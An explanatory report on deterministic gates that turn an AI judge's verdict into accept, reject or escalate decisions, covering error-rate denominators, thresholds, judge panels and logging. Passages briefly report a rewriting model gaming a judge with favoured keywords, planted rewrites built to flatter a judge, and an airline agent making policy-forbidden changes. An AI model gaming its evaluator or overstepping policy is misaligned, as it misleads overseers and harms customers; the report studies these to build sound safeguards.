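# Rule-based gates on automated decisions: when to abstain and how to publish an honest error rate

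## What a decision gate is and what errors it can make

A decision gate is a fixed rule that turns a machine's assessment of a case into an action. Organisations use gates where cases arrive faster than staff can read them, such as refund claims, social network posts, machine translations and answers that a chatbot is about to give a customer. A model assesses each case, and the rule then lets the case through, stops it or hands it to a person. The rule may be only a few lines long, but working out how often the system goes wrong is harder because "error rate" could mean several different percentages.

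In a refund system, for example, the judge (the model that assesses the case) returns a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Based on that output, the gate accepts the claim and pays the refund, rejects the claim and refuses the refund, or abstains and escalates the claim to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. A simple rule might accept claims judged "valid" with a confidence of at least 0.95, reject claims judged "invalid" with a confidence of at least 0.98, and escalate the rest. These two scores, at which the gate's action changes, are called thresholds.

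*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of this shape, with a stronger model in place of the reviewer. The judge, a commercial service named JEV, picks the better of two answers and returns a probability for each choice. The gate keeps the verdict if the larger probability reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise passes the pair to GPT-6 Astra, a far more expensive model. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the gate escalated 31%, and the chain was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. The share escalated was 25% on a benchmark of mostly ordinary chat, safety and reasoning questions, and 65% on a harder one built around expert knowledge, mathematics and code. The share of cases a gate decides alone therefore depends on the cases it receives as well as on the gate itself.

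The research literature uses "reject" and "accept" differently from this report. Since the 1970s, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), statisticians and computer scientists have studied models that may decline to answer, an idea they call the "reject option". In that work, rejecting a case means abstaining from it, while in a refund gate it means turning the claim down. Li and colleagues "accept" a verdict whichever way it goes, but in a refund gate, accepting a claim means approving it.

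### What "deterministic" covers

A process is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The gate is deterministic because the same verdict with the same score always leads to the same action, so anyone who has the rule can check the result. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that the judge's verdict should be advisory and that mechanical checks should determine the final decision, with a failed check overriding a model's approval. Wahi makes this argument after months of running systems that automatically rewrote their own instructions for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment.

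The judge may not meet the same standard. Engineers usually try to make a language model repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both with four judges on one cloud platform and ran each judge ten times on identical material. When the judges compared two answers, the share of comparisons on which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for the steadiest judge to 9.7% for the least steady. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons in one benchmark. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

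Ayyagari measured the effect but did not establish its cause, which is most likely rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, servers process many requests together in a batch and choose the order of addition according to the batch's shape. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, the last digit determines which one the model produces. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason why most hosted models are not repeatable. An organisation that runs its own model can remove the problem, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for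 a version of its software that does this.

For a refund gate, this affects claims near a threshold. A claim that scores 0.951 on Monday and 0.949 on Tuesday gets an automatic refund on Monday but goes to a reviewer on Tuesday, under the same rule. The phrase "deterministic gate" accurately describes the rule, but it would be misleading for the whole chain unless someone has shown that the judge is repeatable too. Ayyagari's percentages should not be applied to refund claims, because they come from comparisons between answers, many of them close. Totals move much less than single verdicts. When Wahi re-ran an unchanged set of between 9 and 100 test cases, the result typically shifted by one case at most. An error rate can therefore stay steady between runs even when the outcome for a particular customer changes.

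Repeatability is also not evidence of accuracy. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Likewise, a deterministic gate can refuse the same valid claim on every run.

### A month of refund claims

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a month, 9,000 valid and 1,000 invalid. The gate handles them as follows.

| True status of the claim | Accepted | Escalated | Rejected | Total |
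|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid | 7,440 | 1,500 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Invalid | 60 | 500 | 440 | 1,000 |
| All claims | 7,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

Filling in the first column requires information that the gate never had. "Valid" and "invalid" are reference labels, the answers treated as true when scoring the decisions. The retailer might obtain them by having experienced staff fully investigate each claim. Prevalence is the share of incoming cases that should be stopped, which here is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

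The gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets through a case that should have been stopped, and a false rejection stops a case that should have gone through. In this example, the gate happened to make 60 of each. The retailer loses money on a false acceptance, while an honest customer goes without a refund after a false rejection.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the gate decides without a person. The gate accepted 7,500 claims and rejected 500, so it decided 8,000 out of 10,000, a coverage of 80%. The selective error rate is the share of these automatic decisions that are wrong. Here 120 of the 8,000 were wrong, so the rate is 1.5%.

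Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define both quantities in terms of probabilities, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) writes them as simple counts. For a gate with a single threshold t, let N be the number of cases, D(t) the number with a confidence of at least t, and W(t) the number of wrong verdicts among those. Then:

coverage = D(t) / N

selective error rate = W(t) / D(t)

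Coverage and the selective error rate both depend on the threshold t. Raising t shrinks D(t). If the confidence score is informative, this removes a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones, so the error rate falls along with the coverage. A retailer could bring its selective error rate close to zero by letting the gate decide only the most obvious claims and sending thousands of others to staff. A selective error rate of 1.5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that the gate decided 80% of the claims.

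The whole-process error rate is the number of wrong final decisions, by machine or reviewer, divided by the number of all cases. The retailer cannot work it out from the table, which records that 2,000 claims went to reviewers but not what the reviewers decided. It cannot be lower than 1.2%, because the gate's own 120 mistakes are already final, and any mistakes by reviewers come on top. Published work often stops short of this figure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a judge that flags uncertain cases for human review, and they calibrate it to keep the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a chosen level. A footnote adds that they did not implement the review. Their guarantee is a sound statement about the selective error rate, and it leaves open how often a system with real reviewers would go wrong. (Other ways of counting escalated claims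 exist, and they give other figures.)

### Why 60 mistakes can be 6% or 0.8%

The 60 false acceptances are 6% of the 1,000 invalid claims and 0.8% of the 7,500 accepted claims. A fraud investigator would want the 6%, which is the chance that an invalid claim gets an automatic refund. An accountant checking the month's automatic refunds would want the 0.8%, which is the share of them that the retailer should not have paid. Similarly, the 60 false rejections are 0.7% of valid claims but 12% of rejected claims.

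Prevalence drives the difference. The gate accepts 6% of invalid claims and 82.7% of valid ones, and there are nine valid claims for every invalid one, so valid claims swamp the accepted pile:

(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.827) = 0.006 / 0.750 = 0.8%

Suppose the mix of claims changes while the gate treats each kind exactly as before. Out of 10,000 claims, the results would then be:

| | 1% of claims invalid | 10% invalid | 40% invalid |
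|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of invalid claims that the gate accepts | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of accepted claims that are invalid | 0.07% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Share of rejected claims that are valid | 60% | 12% | 2.2% |
| Coverage | 83% | 80% | 70% |
| Selective error rate | 0.9% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Only the first row is the same in every column. The selective error rate more than quadruples from the first column to the last, even though the judge and the rule don't change. At 1% prevalence, most of the customers the gate turns away have valid claims.

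Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a German public health example of a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, only 2.0% of positive results are correct. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, 81.6% are correct. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students, and depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants got it wrong. Earlier research that they review found that people do better with counts of people than with percentages, though still not reliably well, which is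 a reason to print a table of counts next to any percentage.

Two gates can therefore be compared by the share of their accepted cases that are wrong only if both faced a similar mix of cases. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* makes the same point about medical devices. Rates within the valid and invalid groups are safer to compare, but they can change too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable but notes that features of the population can shift them in practice. This could easily happen with refund claims. An organised fraud ring would raise the prevalence of invalid claims, and its claims might well be more convincing than earlier ones, in which case the 6% would also rise.

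A judge's mistakes also distort the share of cases it approves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a language model that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If every answer in a batch were incorrect, this judge would still mark about 30% of them correct. The refund gate accepts 75% of claims in a month when 90% are valid, so its acceptance rate does not measure how honest the customers are.

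The choice of denominator has already shaped public argument about live facial recognition, which police in London use to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people and alert officers to a match. A false alert is equivalent to a false rejection, since it stops somebody who should have walked on. The Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts in a year and gave the rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the same deployments with 962 arrests, so false alerts were probably a small minority of all alerts. The British Transport Police then tried the technology at railway stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false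 alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is also 0.0003% of faces, even though the only alert was false. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the trial ended with more than 500,000 faces scanned, still one false match, and no arrests directly from the system.

One alert is too few to support a percentage, and the two forces may have used different lists and settings. Part of the explanation is probably that very few wanted people passed the station cameras. In any case, a reader who saw only the rate per face could not tell the two deployments apart.

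The retailer is in a similar position. From one month's decisions, it could truthfully report 0.8%, 1.5%, 6% or 12%, and each figure would describe real mistakes by the same gate. Which figure may it publish as the gate's error rate, and what must it publish with it?

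## Writing the rule that follows the machine's judgement

An error rate describes one particular rule, so the retailer has to settle its rule before it can measure or publish anything. A rule for refund claims could be as short as this:

| Line | Condition | Action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The retailer has already refunded this order in full | Reject |
| 2 | The claim is for more than the customer paid | Escalate |
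| 3 | The judge's output is missing or unreadable | Escalate |
| 4 | The judge returns "valid" with a confidence of at least 0.95 | Accept |
| 5 | The judge returns "invalid" with a confidence of at least 0.98 | Reject |
| 6 | Anything else | Escalate |

The software works down the list and applies the first line that fits. Lines 1 and 2 are hard rules, which rest on facts in the retailer's records and apply however confident the judge is. Lines 4 and 5 apply thresholds to the judge's scores, and choosing those thresholds is a separate problem. Line 6 ensures that every claim gets an outcome.

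### A format that software can check

The gate can only act on output that software can read. Engineers therefore ask the judge for a fixed set of fields, usually in JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a name. For a refund claim, the fields might be a reason, a verdict and a confidence score.

The order of the fields can matter because a language model writes from left to right. If the score comes first, the model may simply produce a reason that fits it. Wahi had a model rate the quality of 54 collections of code from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting the rating criteria brought no improvement, and after the fourth the model matched the reference ratings on 42.6% of collections. Moving the reason ahead of the score, with the criteria unchanged, raised this to 51.9%. That is a gain of five collections in a single run, which is enough to justify trying the change but is only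 weak evidence that it works.

Another approach is to drop the reason and ask smaller questions. Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, had a model grade how well skills from ESCO, a European list of 13,939 skills, fit sentences from job advertisements. Instead of asking for a grade, they asked up to four yes/no questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the skill belong to the same field of work as the sentence?
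2. Does the sentence mention or directly imply the activity?
3. Is the skill at the right level of detail?
4. Is it equivalent to a skill that a human annotator had already chosen?

The model answers a chain of questions, each with a single true-or-false field, and the first "no" sets the grade. A human expert graded 280 pairs without seeing the model's grades. The chain matched the expert's grade exactly on 58.6% of pairs, compared with 52.5% when the same model gave a reason and a grade in one step, and 46.1% when it gave only a grade. The chain needs up to four calls to the model per pair, but engineers can trace each disagreement to one question and rewrite only that one.

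The software should check the model's output before using it. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system at a financial institution. A model proposes which service should handle a request, and ordinary code decides whether to send the request there. The code first checks that it can parse the output, then that every value comes from a closed list, and then that the values fit together. In a refund gate, these checks would catch a verdict of "partly valid", a confidence of 95 instead of 0.95, or a claim number that belongs to somebody else.

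If a check fails, the software shows the model its faulty output and the list of errors, and asks once for a corrected version. The model may repair the format but not change its choice. Without that restriction, the software could keep asking until an answer passed. If the corrected version also fails, the software applies a preset outcome that never sends the request on. When Cao and colleagues ran six models on 160 cases each, only one of the 960 outputs was still invalid after the repair.

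### Hard rules and what they may override

Hard rules come before scores because the retailer's records are better evidence on some points than a judge's reading of the customer's message. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on a simulated airline help desk, where a model could cancel or change bookings even when airline policy forbade it. They added four fixed checks that compared each proposed change with the booking database and blocked forbidden ones. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In one task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to get a cancellation. Because the checks used only the database, this account could not influence them, and the system handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without the checks.

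In Wahi's precedence rule for such checks, M is 1 if a proposal passes every mechanical check and 0 if it fails any, and T is 1 if the reviewing model approves the proposal and 0 otherwise. The proposal goes ahead only if M × T = 1. The model therefore can't override a mechanical rejection, but it can still reject a proposal that passes every mechanical check.

Over about 50 rounds of rewriting instructions, Wahi's fixed gates stopped or reversed 13 proposed changes. Six of the 13 had passed the mechanical checks and the model had approved them, but they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi's paper is a field report on single runs with one family of models and test suites of 9 to 100 cases. It shows that a model can approve harmful changes, but the study is too small to show how often this happens.

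The rule also needs adapting for refunds, because a wrong rejection there costs an honest customer their money, whereas in Wahi's system it led only to another attempt at rewriting some instructions. A failed hard check should always prevent automatic acceptance, but it should lead to automatic rejection only if the check is almost never wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited their checks against the correct course of action for each task. The check on cancellations was right in all 161 of its blocks, while a check on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of 42. Both were deterministic, and nothing in their form showed which one was faulty. It would be sensible for the retailer to have every new hard rule escalate cases at first, and reject them only after an audit.

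Two hard rules can also apply to the same case and lead to different actions. This happened in 23 of the 320 cases that Cao and colleagues used for their main tests. They give each rule a priority number, and the software follows the matching rule with the lowest number. The last rule has no conditions, so it covers every remaining case, and the software raises an error if it is missing. If a rule blocks the model's first choice, the software doesn't fall back on the model's second choice. For the retailer, this means a blocked full refund should not become an automatic partial refund just because the judge also considered one.

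Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, compared a fixed gate with a judge in the same role. A small model rewrote the instructions that another model followed to compress text, and the gate or judge decided whether to keep each rewrite. The fixed gate counted how many required items survived in the compressed text and applied a statistical test to the change. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, scored the text from 0 to 10. Wang and Kong planted rewrites designed to please a judge without improving the result, such as by adding flattering phrases or echoing the scoring criteria. Across 11 placements in three runs, the fixed gate kept none of these rewrites and the judge kept 8. The fixed gate also kept the one real improvement in all three runs, while the judge never did.

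The result is striking, but the experiment is small. The 11 placements used only five kinds of bad rewrite, on one task. The fixed gate also had an advantage, because the count it relied on was the same count that defined a real improvement. A retailer has no such formula for whether a claim is valid, which is why it uses a judge. The judge's vulnerability to text written to win its approval does carry over, because people who make refund claims can write that kind of text too.

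### Combining several judges

Adding a second judge prevents fewer false acceptances when the two judges make the same errors, and it can make the gate reject more valid claims. Suppose two judges each accept 6% of invalid claims and reject 2% of valid ones, and the gate pays only if both accept. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of invalid claims. If the second judge shares half of the first judge's misses, both will accept 0.06 × 0.5 = 3%. Out of 1,000 invalid claims, false acceptances fall from 60 to about 4 in the first case, but only to 30 in the second. The gate also rejects a valid claim whenever either judge does. With independent errors, it rejects 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% of valid claims, about twice as many as with one judge.

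The gate can avoid most of these false rejections by escalating a claim when the judges disagree. The table compares the two rules for the retailer's 9,000 valid and 1,000 invalid claims. The last column assumes that the judges share half of their errors of each kind.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Accept if both accept, otherwise reject** | | |
| Invalid claims accepted | 0.36% | 3% |
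| Valid claims rejected | 3.96% | 3% |
| **Decide if both agree, otherwise escalate** | | |
| Invalid claims accepted | 0.36% | 3% |
| Valid claims rejected | 0.04% | 1% |
| Claims escalated | 466 | 240 |

Shared errors make the second rule look better than it is, because the judges disagree about half as often and fewer claims go to staff. But the gate also pays about eight times as many invalid claims. A low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence that two judges are right.

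The assumption that judges share half of their errors is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates on 560 actions by AI agents that the gates should have stopped. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One judge combined with a set of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. That figure rests on only seven joint misses, but it suggests that judges and fixed rules tend to fail on different cases, so adding a fixed rule may give more protection than adding a second judge.

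Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to convert a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found r = 0.39. The nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

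The best single judge in Kohli's tests roughly equalled the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for e-commerce data with a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions. This panel outperformed every one of its members, even though its 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so an organisation that wants a second judge should choose a model from another developer rather than give the first one new instructions.

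A panel can also weight its members. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, let three models vote on whether a machine translation was fit to publish without human editing, meaning that it had no major or critical errors. They combined the votes by logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Each x is 1 if that judge passes the translation and 0 if not. The weights w and the constant b come from past cases with known answers. The panel passes the translation if p reaches a threshold. The tests covered logistics, information technology (IT) and media. They included nine target languages or regional variants, with 60 to 149 text segments for each.

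With instructions written for this decision, the panel corrected an error by the best single judge on 7.6% to 19.6% of segments and introduced a new one on 2.2% to 2.8%. With one set of general instructions, the media panel corrected errors on 8.0% of segments and introduced them on 17.6%. With another, it corrected errors on 1.1% and introduced them on 2.9%. Both results are exceptions to Norris and Yanishevsky's own conclusion that panels correct more errors than they introduce under all the instructions they tried.

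Their published weights also show how odd a learned rule can be. For logistics, the weights were 0.17, 0.29 and 0.54, b was 0.87 and the threshold was 0.708. If no judge passes a segment, p is 0.705 and the panel holds it back. If only the judge with the smallest weight passes it, p is 0.740 and the panel publishes it. The panel therefore publishes any segment that at least one judge passes. For IT, one judge had a weight of −1.29, which the researchers take as a sign that its verdicts tended to contradict the truth in that field. When that judge passes a segment, p never exceeds 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.836, so the panel holds the segment back even if the other two judges pass it. Three yes/no votes have only eight possible patterns, so anyone who deploys such a panel can list the action for each and check that the rule makes sense.

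Veys and colleagues used a simpler method for their skill grades. A second judge, from a different model family, rechecked the last two questions for pairs that had reached that stage, and it could lower a grade but never raise one. This works like Wahi's precedence rule, with a second model in place of the mechanical check. The second judge lowered 6,449 of 31,557 grades, about a fifth, and added roughly 1% more model calls. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the researchers changed the instructions at the same time. The final grades were still too high on 29% of the pairs the human expert checked and too low on 12%.

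### When something breaks

Judges time out, providers change their software, and outputs arrive in the wrong format. Somebody has to decide in advance what the gate does in these cases, because otherwise whoever wrote the error-handling code will have decided it.

Wahi gives an example from an early prototype. One model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge produced prose with none of the expected rating fields, and the software handled the resulting errors by silently substituting a score of 3 on every dimension. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system promoted the broken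 instructions as the best version so far, and only a human audit exposed the mistake.

The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose that 5% of the month's outputs, or 500 claims, are unreadable and the software records each of them as "valid". About 450 of these claims are valid, so the default is right about 90% of the time. Coverage rises from 80% to 81% and the selective error rate from 1.5% to 2.0%, which might look like an ordinary bad month. But false acceptances rise from 60 to 107, and no person or machine has assessed the extra claims.

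Defaulting to "invalid" would be no better. In another of Wahi's cases, a change of instructions made a model return its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring program could not read them, so it either crashed or reported a pass rate of 0%. Unreadable output is evidence about the software and only very weak evidence about the claim, so it must lead to escalation or a visible failure, and never to a verdict.

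Reddy and colleagues chose a different default for their airline checks. If a check crashes, the software logs the error and lets the proposed change through, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate requests. That may be reasonable in an experiment, but a refund gate that did this would pay claims whenever a check crashed. Cao and colleagues' software, by contrast, won't start if someone has configured it to send requests on after a failure.

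Escalation is limited by reviewers' capacity. Reviewers normally receive about 67 of the retailer's claims a day, but if the judge is down for a day, they receive nearly all of the 333 that arrive. The retailer could instead hold those claims and rerun them when the judge is back, since a refund that arrives a day late does less harm than a wrong decision. Either way, the software should raise an alarm, because a small but steady number of unreadable outputs is easy to miss.

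### Versions, logs and replay

When a customer complains, the retailer has to be able to show which line of the rule decided the claim. To do this, it has to store the judge's original output and reapply the same version of the rule to it, because the judge may return a different answer if run again.

The log that Cao and colleagues propose has an entry for each decision, containing:

- an identifier for the request
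- digital fingerprints of the rules and the list of services in force
- the model's proposal and the results of the validity checks
- the rule that decided the case, and the final outcome
- any repair or fallback
- the model's identity as the provider reported it

An exact replay also needs the facts the rule used, as they stood when it ran. An order that had no refund on Monday may have one by Friday, and line 1 of the retailer's rule would then give a different result.

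The model's reported identity matters because it can differ from the model the customer requested. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those batches, only a field in the provider's response showed the change. Yang had requested the model by its general name rather than a dated version name, which is convenient and common.

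Instructions and rules can also come to contradict each other if people keep them in separate files. Wahi's models were told they could propose up to four edits and three examples at a time, but the mechanical checks rejected anything beyond two edits or one example, so a model could follow its instructions and still fail. Generating the instructions and rules from a single source would prevent this.

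Stored outputs are useful for testing a change as well as for investigating a complaint. If the retailer is considering lowering the acceptance threshold from 0.95 to 0.93, it can apply the new rule to last month's outputs and list every claim that would have moved from a reviewer to an automatic refund. Staff can then review those claims before the change goes live. This method can't predict the effect of a new judge, because the new judge would have to assess the cases afresh.

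### How much to leave to the judge

Fixed rules deal badly with meaning. Wahi's checks searched for wording that told a model to open files or run commands, and the same request in unfamiliar words would have passed. The rules in Yang's study missed about 6% of the actions they should have stopped in the two collections closest to the rules' development, and 52.9% in a field they didn't cover. A rule can check whether a retailer has already refunded an order, but a list of keywords would be a poor way to judge whether "the coat smells of damp" describes a defect.

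A faulty rule also makes the same mistake every time, as the baggage check did in 40 of its 42 blocks. This is bad for everyone the rule affects, but it makes the fault easier to find and correct permanently.

People can learn a rule, too. If the retailer pays all claims under €20 without further checks, it should expect many claims for €19.90. Wahi withheld the list of phrases used in the checks, because publishing it would have shown how to avoid them. Replacing rules with a judge doesn't solve this problem. In one of Wahi's systems, the model that rewrote instructions learned to use keywords that a judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

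The best evidence for leaving more to the judge comes from Cao and colleagues, although their own system uses code to apply the rules. When they gave a model all the rules and let it make the whole decision in one step, it was right on 95.5% of 200 cases. The system with code was right on 97.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a model without the rules was right on only 41.0%. In a second test, each of 40 requests appeared twice with one relevant fact changed, such as the customer's permission to trade. The model with the rules got both versions right for all 40 requests, and the system with code did so for 37. In the other three, the model in that system had picked the wrong service and no rule caught the mistake. Written rules therefore made a very large difference, but it mattered little whether code or a capable model applied them.

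*Route Before Response* used invented policies and reconstructed requests, and nobody was trying to deceive the system. *NOMOS* (2026) found a larger gap with a weaker judge. A fixed gate completed 32% of simulated airline tasks correctly in all five attempts, while a local model in the same role completed 16%. Wang and Kong also limit their conclusion to small local models and consider a judge defensible where stronger models are available.

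As models improve, accuracy will probably become a weaker reason for hard rules. But the retailer will still be able to replay a hard rule exactly, and nothing a customer says will make the rule ignore a database. Hard rules are therefore the better choice for facts the retailer can look up, while the judge should handle questions of meaning. Most refund claims raise such questions and match neither of the retailer's hard rules, so their outcome depends on the two scores in lines 4 and 5.

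## When the gate should abstain and how to set its thresholds

So far, nothing justifies the retailer's two thresholds, 0.95 for accepting a claim and 0.98 for rejecting one. The retailer could choose them by putting a price on each kind of mistake and on a review, then having the gate take the cheapest action. Or it could set a maximum error rate and find the loosest thresholds that keep the gate's errors within that limit. Both methods need a confidence score that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and labelled claims to check the score against.

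### The cheapest action for each claim

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In the simplest version, every error has a loss of 1 and every review has a loss of r. If the judge's verdict has a probability q of being right, deciding automatically has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the gate should escalate when 1 − q > r. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the gate should never escalate if r is greater than 1/2.

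Errors in a refund gate don't all cost the same. Suppose that a false acceptance costs the retailer €200, a false rejection costs €20 and a review costs €5, and that reviewers are always right. Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid. The expected costs are then:

accept: 200 × p

reject: 20 × (1 − p)

escalate: 5

Accepting is cheaper than a review if 200p < 5, which means p is below 2.5%. Rejecting is cheaper than a review if 20(1 − p) < 5, which means p is above 75%. The gate should escalate every case in between.

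| Probability that the claim is invalid | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | €2.00 | €19.80 | €5.00 | Accept |
| 10% | €20.00 | €18.00 | €5.00 | Escalate |
| 80% | €160.00 | €4.00 | €5.00 | Reject |

The escalation band is lopsided because the two kinds of error have different costs, €200 and €20. The band disappears if a review costs more than 200 × 20 / (200 + 20), or about €18. Reviewers' mistakes raise the real cost of a review and so narrow the band.

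If the judge's scores were true probabilities, the retailer should accept at a confidence of 0.975 and reject at 0.75. Its current acceptance threshold of 0.95 makes sense if a false acceptance costs 5 / 0.05 = €100, and its rejection threshold of 0.98 makes sense if a false rejection costs 5 / 0.02 = €250. The €250 figure may be closer to what the retailer believes a false rejection costs. An estimate of €20 might cover a complaint and some lost goodwill but not the customer's money. Chow's rule doesn't specify whose losses to count, but if the retailer also counted a €60 loss to the customer, it should reject only above 1 − 5/80, or about 94%.

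The cost of a false acceptance also depends on the size of the claim. If that cost equals the amount paid out, the gate can accept a €20 claim with up to a 25% chance of being invalid, but a €2,000 claim only if that chance is below 0.25%. Few judges could support a figure that low, so a hard rule that escalates every large claim is probably better.

At these prices, the month in the earlier example cost €12,000 in false acceptances, €1,200 in false rejections and €10,000 in reviews, or €23,200 in total. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would have cost €50,000, so the gate saved €26,800. Its acceptance threshold could still be wrong. Only 0.8% of accepted claims were invalid, far below the 2.5% limit, but that is an average over all accepted claims, and Chow's rule concerns the ones nearest the threshold. If 20 of the nearest 400 were invalid, accepting those 400 cost €4,000, while reviewing them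 would have cost €2,000.

The weak point of the rule is p. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates, as any language model's are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that in this situation separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off between errors and abstentions, based on results from classifying remote-sensing images. The practical remedy is to check how claims scored 0.98 actually turn out, rather than treat the score as a 98% probability. The retailer can take past claims with known answers, add up what the errors and reviews would have cost at each pair of thresholds, and choose the pair with the lowest total.

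### Where the confidence score comes from

A confidence score can fail in two ways. It may be badly calibrated, so that verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. The retailer can correct for that by using labelled cases to move the threshold. Or the score may rank cases badly, giving wrong verdicts as much confidence as right ones, in which case no threshold will help. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

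Confidence scores commonly come from three sources. Some models output the probability they assign to each possible verdict. Any language model can generate a confidence score when prompted. The software can also run the judge several times under varied conditions and measure how much the runs agree.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared all three on a judge that picks the better of two texts. For the third, they showed the model five choices made by one human annotator before asking for its verdict, repeated this with examples from four other annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They call this "simulated annotators". As a control, they ran the same procedure with random labels on the examples. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the results were:

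| Confidence signal | Calibration error, chat answers | AUROC, chat answers | Calibration error, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Agreement, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Agreement, real annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Agreement performed better, but random labels produced most of the improvement in calibration. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking in several different ways, and only part from imitating particular people.

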